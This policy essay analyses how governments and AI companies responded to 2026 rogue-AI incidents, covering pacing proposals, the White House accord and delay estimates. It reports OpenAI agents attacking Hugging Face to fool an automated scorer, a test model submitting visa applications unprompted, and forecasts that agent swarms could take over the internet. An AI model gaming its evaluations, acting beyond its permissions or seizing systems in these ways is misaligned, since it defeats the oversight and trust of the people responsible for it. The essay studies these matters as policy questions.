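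A state may also react more to having been vulnerable than to the danger itself. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, a Soviet diplomat reportedly warned an American official that the United States would never be able to do that to his country again. The Soviet Union then greatly expanded its long-range missile force. Some of the expansion was already planned, but humiliation is a plausible part of the explanation. A country whose power grid failed because of a rogue AI, while its rival's kept running, might draw a similar lesson.

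Participants in RAND's rogue AI exercise worried about this kind of weakness and asked for ways to deter other states from taking advantage of the crisis. Such measures can look threatening to those states. If the United States put its forces on alert while its networks were down, Chinese leaders might not be able to tell whether it was preparing to defend itself or to attack.

An incident can make more AI look like the remedy. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon, after which companies argue that they must hurry to build an AI that can defend against pandemics. COVID-19 prompted a similar rush to develop vaccines. The US government paid companies to develop several at once and to start manufacturing before trials had finished, and the first were ready in under a year. This was a great success, because faster vaccine development did not make the next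 virus more dangerous. But defenders would probably want the most capable AI models, and developing AI faster might make the next rogue system more dangerous.

States could also come to accept accidents as part of competing. RAND (2026), in a paper on competition between nations, suggests that damaging AI incidents may become persistent, and that the value of AI will depend on how much benefit remains after subtracting the damage. This gives states a reason to invest in safety, since a country with fewer accidents would keep more of the benefit. But it gives them no reason to slow down if they expect the benefits to exceed the damage. A government that accepted every incident as part of competing could also miss signs that the next one might be unrecoverable.

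Even a government that wanted to restrain AI might be too busy with the emergency to do so. The pandemic delayed a meeting of governments to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty from April 2020 to August 2022. AI research continued in the meantime, and OpenAI published GPT-3, an early large language model, in May 2020. If a rogue AI damaged payment systems or hospitals, the officials best able to negotiate a slowdown might spend months restoring services, while companies whose data centres still worked kept training models.

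## What did governments and companies do after the 2026 incidents?

Governments responded to the 2026 incidents mainly with statements and voluntary safety rules, and no government is known to have made developers train their next models more slowly. OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some of their training. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

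### The staff petition

On July 29, eight days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, Euronews' *The people building AI are asking governments to 'decelerate' the industry* (2026) reported that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed a petition to the US government. The petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,386 signatories. They want the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They don't ask for the slowdown itself. According to one comment published with the petition, pacing AI can work only internationally, and doing it badly could make things worse.

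According to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Anthropic endorsed the petition, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several co-founders signed it. The company linked its support to its research on *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to build better AI. The petition is also about automating AI research and does not mention the Hugging Face attack. The attack probably drew more attention to the petition, but automated AI research gave the signers a separate reason to worry.

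### Amodei's call and Trump's reply

On September 12, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do.

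Amodei accepted that the attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he argued that a more capable group of agents with similar misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive or attack anyone, so researchers would have learned little from them. He compared studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thinks even an extra year or two of that work could greatly reduce the risk.

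His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other is complying.

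Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting the training of new models.

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI publicly agreed with him that day (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Microsoft's chief executive also indicated support, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had already opposed a slowdown. OpenAI's Sam Altman went a little further, telling *Fortune* that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public before 2027 because of safety concerns, and that its officials had discussed pausing tests.

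The companies gave up little by agreeing in public. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, describes a kind of prisoner's dilemma in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. This is closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to do the same. Martin adds that investors push against slowing down, and AI shares fell in the week after the essay.

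President Trump rejected the idea of an AI slowdown on Sunday. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes him telling reporters in Ireland that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI, wins". He said that "negative forces" were exaggerating the danger. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he called the warnings a hoax on Monday during a live phone call with Huang.

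House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States. His concern is a reason not to stop alone, but it doesn't apply to an agreement under which China stops too, which was the last step in Amodei's plan.

David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He was right that a company can delay its own models, and Anthropic did so two months later. But he ignored the companies' main concern, which is what their rivals would do in the meantime. Sacks also suspected them of selfish motives, since they could face enormous liability if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. If so, liability already gives them a financial reason to be cautious.

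### Could the US government have slowed AI down?

The Trump administration had already taken Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market in June of that year because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar notes that it had to use export-control law because the United States has no law specific to AI safety. Parekh says that the ban lasted twenty days and that the government then restricted OpenAI's best models too.

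The ban was the most forceful action any government took against leading AI models in 2026, and it came before the public knew about any of the incidents. It addressed people misusing AI rather than AI escaping control, and it restricted the models' release but not the training of new ones. Still, it shows that the White House could act within days when it wanted to. The AI Futures Project believes that the US government could require American companies to pace their development with almost no further preparation. So the government's refusal in September seems to have been a choice rather than the result of lacking the means.

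Congress did not act either. Garekar describes loose proposals, including one to ban superintelligent AI, but no firm plans. In November, members of Congress and the state of California proposed emergency shutdown powers. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that by the end of that month, calls for new restrictions were growing and the midterm elections were about to change the balance of power in Washington. Congress may therefore be more willing to act in 2027.

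### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page, deliberately light-touch document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. The accord mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

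Sacks presented the accord as the companies accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called it "a start". That same day, OpenAI launched a set of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant, and the accord did not require it to hold them back.

The White House also set up a task force, which it calls the Super Intelligence Force. On October 13, Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reported that its first "action" followed an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. Two days later Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force had formally adopted its charter. The visa incident was minor compared with the Hugging Face attack, but the government responded quickly when its own State Department was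 affected.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the task force agreed on some with the companies. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, give the dates:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
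| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of independent board members to review compliance |

The controls are meant partly to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach fit that concern quite well, so the accord addresses what went wrong.

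The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on December 31 and train its next model before the auditor reports. None of the five commitments requires a company to delay a model if the auditor finds a problem. An audit might still slow development indirectly, for instance if a bad report alarmed a company's board or insurers.

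### China

The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on October 2 that Trump also declined to work with China on AI safety, although he had made progress on the subject with President Xi Jinping at a summit. This refusal may matter more than his rejection of a unilateral pause. Johnson and others argued against slowing down by saying that China would continue, and negotiating with China is the way to find out whether it would.

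Beijing did not take up Amodei's proposal in September either, and Chinese state media treated American talk of a slowdown as containment, with some reason. Amodei wants pacing to preserve the American lead, and he wrote in November that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If both countries stopped where they are, the United States would keep that lead. An agreement that let China partly catch up might interest Beijing more, but it would be harder to defend in Washington.

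China's government nevertheless became more openly concerned about AI during the autumn. On November 3, its economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering an AI system's whole life, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

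The essay is evidence of what the Party allows its theorists to say, and so some evidence of what its leaders think. It does not commit China to anything, and faster legislation would not necessarily slow development. But the essay weakens the claim that Chinese leaders don't believe in the danger and so would never consider restraint.

### Australia, Europe and the countries without leading AI companies

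The race harmed Australia, though the country took little part in it. By November, the Australian government was planning stricter AI rules in response to the Medicare breach. Such rules could force companies to report breaches sooner, which would fix the most obvious failure in that case. They could do little to slow AI development, because Australia has no leading AI developer. The government could bar a company from selling its models to Australians, but the lost sales would probably be too small to change the company's training schedule.

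A European Union law passed in 2024 was due to give the European Commission the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The law was not a response to the incidents, but it gives the EU a way to act on the next one. In Britain, the AI Security Institute worked to make its own hacking tests more secure.

Many governments wanted to go further than the accord. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory audits, though lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls. Mandatory audits would improve on voluntary ones because a company in a hurry could not skip them, but they would slow development only if companies could not go ahead with a model that failed.

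### OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's delay

OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face attack. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), which summarises a company post of November 30, OpenAI said it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that this had hurt its competitive position. This is the clearest case of an incident leading to a slowdown. How much OpenAI slowed down depends on how long the pause lasted and how much other research continued. It still had new products to launch in September.

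Anthropic announced its delay on the same day. Amodei wrote that the company would require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models. It therefore postponed the next model's *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Pretraining moved from November to January. The delay is at least six weeks, and Lotz reports that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The company planned to use the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft.

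*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the delay as one of several voluntary measures. Anthropic also paused launches of new models and gave evaluators employee-like access. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on more capable ones. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Roger Dearnaley adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

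Pausing a launch only partly addresses the risk of loss of control, because a company can keep using an unreleased model for its own research. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came largely from a model that OpenAI had never planned to release. The 14-day wait is aimed at this internal use.

In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, says that the company's delay was not due to any safety or security incident, or to a credible concern that one had occurred. But in his September essay, he gave the Hugging Face attack as one of two reasons to slow down, and told every company to act as if the attack had happened to it. The most likely explanation is that no new incident caused the delay, but the July attack helped convince him that the whole industry was going too fast.

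Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). This is weak evidence against the view that markets make any delay impossible, since it covers only one morning's trading and the shares had dipped below their launch price the week before.

### Why six weeks becomes two or three days

A six-week delay in pretraining one model delays AI progress by less than six weeks, because research continues with the models a company already has. If the next model would make Anthropic's research 6% faster than the current one does, getting it 42 days late sets the company back by 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days of research. The 6% is invented, and this calculation is much simpler than the AI Futures Project's model, but the result is the right size.

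The group estimates a median of two to three days before dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

The 14-day wait is much shorter than six weeks, but it should have more effect if Anthropic keeps it up, because it applies to every important new model and delays more research as the models become more useful. If a new model doubled the speed of research, a company that waited 14 days to use it would lose as much research as it used to do in 14 days. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

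| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run postponed by six weeks | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| 14-day wait | About 4 weeks | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day wait | 37 days | Superintelligence |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
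| 60–90-day wait | About 3.5–5 months | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | Superintelligence |

The two figures for superintelligence come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), and the rest come from Lifland. The two sources agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland's figures are medians with a lot of uncertainty, and he assumes that companies keep up the waits for as long as AI is taking over AI research. For the longer wait, he also generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

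These delays are small compared with Amodei's target. In September he hoped that pacing might gain an extra year or two. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not gain that much, and 126 days is about a third of a year.

The mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's September plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, when the driver should stop. He now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50 (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

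The criticism is reasonable if the aim is to delay dangerous AI, but less fair as a judgement of what Anthropic gave up. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company with a three-month lead could lose almost half of it. A delay that does very little for the world can therefore still be a large sacrifice for one company. The security work may also matter more than the delay itself. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to stop someone stealing the next model, a forecast of when dangerous capabilities arrive won't include that benefit.

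Lifland supports most of Amodei's proposals but wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. The two governments would then try to negotiate a long slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei still considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable". They disagree partly about how long alignment will take. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so a slowdown by the United States alone cannot be enough.

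### OpenAI's proposal for limits

Also on November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. They argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI should leave people in control, and that this is a reason both to build it and to limit it. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as people became more capable or more confident in AI's safety. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

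OpenAI suggests using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests to tell when a model has reached a limit. The first safety check would concern how well people can monitor the model. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on December 4 that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. That would be unfortunate, since OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face to try to fool an automated scorer.

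The proposal sensibly addresses the problem that a company loses ground if it holds back alone. But it does not specify the first limit or what a company would have to do to pass it. Until companies agree on both, the proposal cannot delay any model. They may also need the government's help, because competition law can make it hard for rivals to agree on how fast to develop their products.

### Statements, controls and slowdowns

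| When | Response | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| July | Staff petition for the tools to slow AI development | Statement |
| After the July attack | OpenAI isolates its tests and extends its monitoring | Safety control |
| After the July attack | OpenAI pauses some training and evaluation | Slowdown |
| September 12 | Amodei calls for pacing and rival chiefs agree | Statement |
| September 12 | Anthropic commits to outside evaluators with employee-like access | Safety control |
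| September 13–14 | Trump rejects a slowdown | Statement |
| September 29 | Six companies sign the White House accord | Safety control, voluntary |
| November 3 | China promises faster AI legislation | Statement until it becomes law |
| November | Australia plans stricter rules; California and members of Congress propose shutdown powers | Statement until they become law |
| November 30 | Anthropic postpones pretraining and pauses launches | Slowdown |
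| November 30 | Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait | Slowdown, if it delays the next models |
| November 30 | OpenAI proposes agreed limits on capability | Statement |
| December 3 | The accord's signatories accept deadlines | Safety control, voluntary |

Every slowdown in the table was a company's decision about its own models. Governments issued statements and one set of voluntary controls. The companies making the most advanced models also know the most about them, which may be why they acted first. They also have an interest in looking responsible, and Anthropic announced its delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading.

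### Public opinion

Most Americans already favoured caution before the incidents. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development down and 8% wanted to speed it up. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if that meant developing AI more slowly. A large majority for restraint in late 2026 would therefore not show that the incidents changed anyone's mind.

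People did talk more about the danger. Martin attributes a shift in opinion to three causes: the Hugging Face attack; the more tangible threat of people misusing AI, including attempts to use Anthropic's models for research that could help build biological weapons; and the gradual effect of more people using AI and more scientists warning about it. In the week before Amodei's essay, the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had also warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Because so much happened at once, even a poll that asked the same question in June and September could not separate the effect of the attack from the rest.

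Politicians may respond more to how strongly people care than to how many agree. A voter who tells a pollster that AI should slow down may still choose a candidate because of prices or immigration. Garekar found that American lawmakers lacked the will to regulate before the November elections, even though they faced growing pressure over AI and the public was turning against data centres.

### Were the incidents too mild to test governments?

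These five months may suggest that states do not slow down after warnings. The United States chose voluntary rules even though it had an unusually clear warning, public support from several company heads for slower development, and legal powers it had used in June. David Tan's model of states already in a race predicts roughly this, since a warning that leaves the prize unchanged gives them little reason to stop.

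The alternative reading is that the incidents did too little harm to be a good test. Nobody died, and the American government lost almost nothing. Given how little harm there was, the government did rather a lot. The White House had a signed accord ten weeks after OpenAI took responsibility for the attack, and the companies' minimum standards are due about four months after that. Few industries have accepted outside auditors so quickly because of an accident that did so little damage.

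The lack of a government slowdown cannot settle which reading is right, because both predict it. Suppose someone begins by giving equal weight to three views about how states behave. The chance that no government would slow AI development in these five months might be as follows:

| View | Chance of no slowdown in five months | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| States never slow down after recoverable incidents | 95% | 33% | 41% |
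| States slow down only after serious harm | 95% | 33% | 41% |
| States slow down after any clear warning | 40% | 33% | 17% |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern does not depend on the exact figures. The events of 2026 are evidence that a clear warning would not be enough, but they provide almost no evidence about what a government would do after an incident that killed a thousand people.

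The reasons politicians gave may be more informative. Trump would find it hard to keep calling the danger a hoax if a rogue AI shut down American hospitals. But he could still argue that whoever wins AI wins, and Johnson could still fear being overtaken by China. Serious harm might therefore persuade the US government that the danger is real and still leave it racing, unless it also came to believe that China would stop. The *Qiushi* essay makes it a little more plausible that China would, but Trump's refusal to work with China makes it harder to find out.

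Experts' warnings also grew stronger without any new disaster. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November the alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicted that AI might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security had greatly improved. Christiano and others were reacting mainly to evidence that AI progress was speeding up. Governments did not slow down in response to that either, which slightly favours the pessimistic reading.

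Whether the controls arrived quickly depends on how soon they will be needed. Amodei wrote in September that agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027. The companies' minimum standards are due to take effect on January 31, between six weeks and about seven months before the danger he described. Anthropic plans to begin pretraining its next model that same month, when the auditors will have been in place for only a few weeks.
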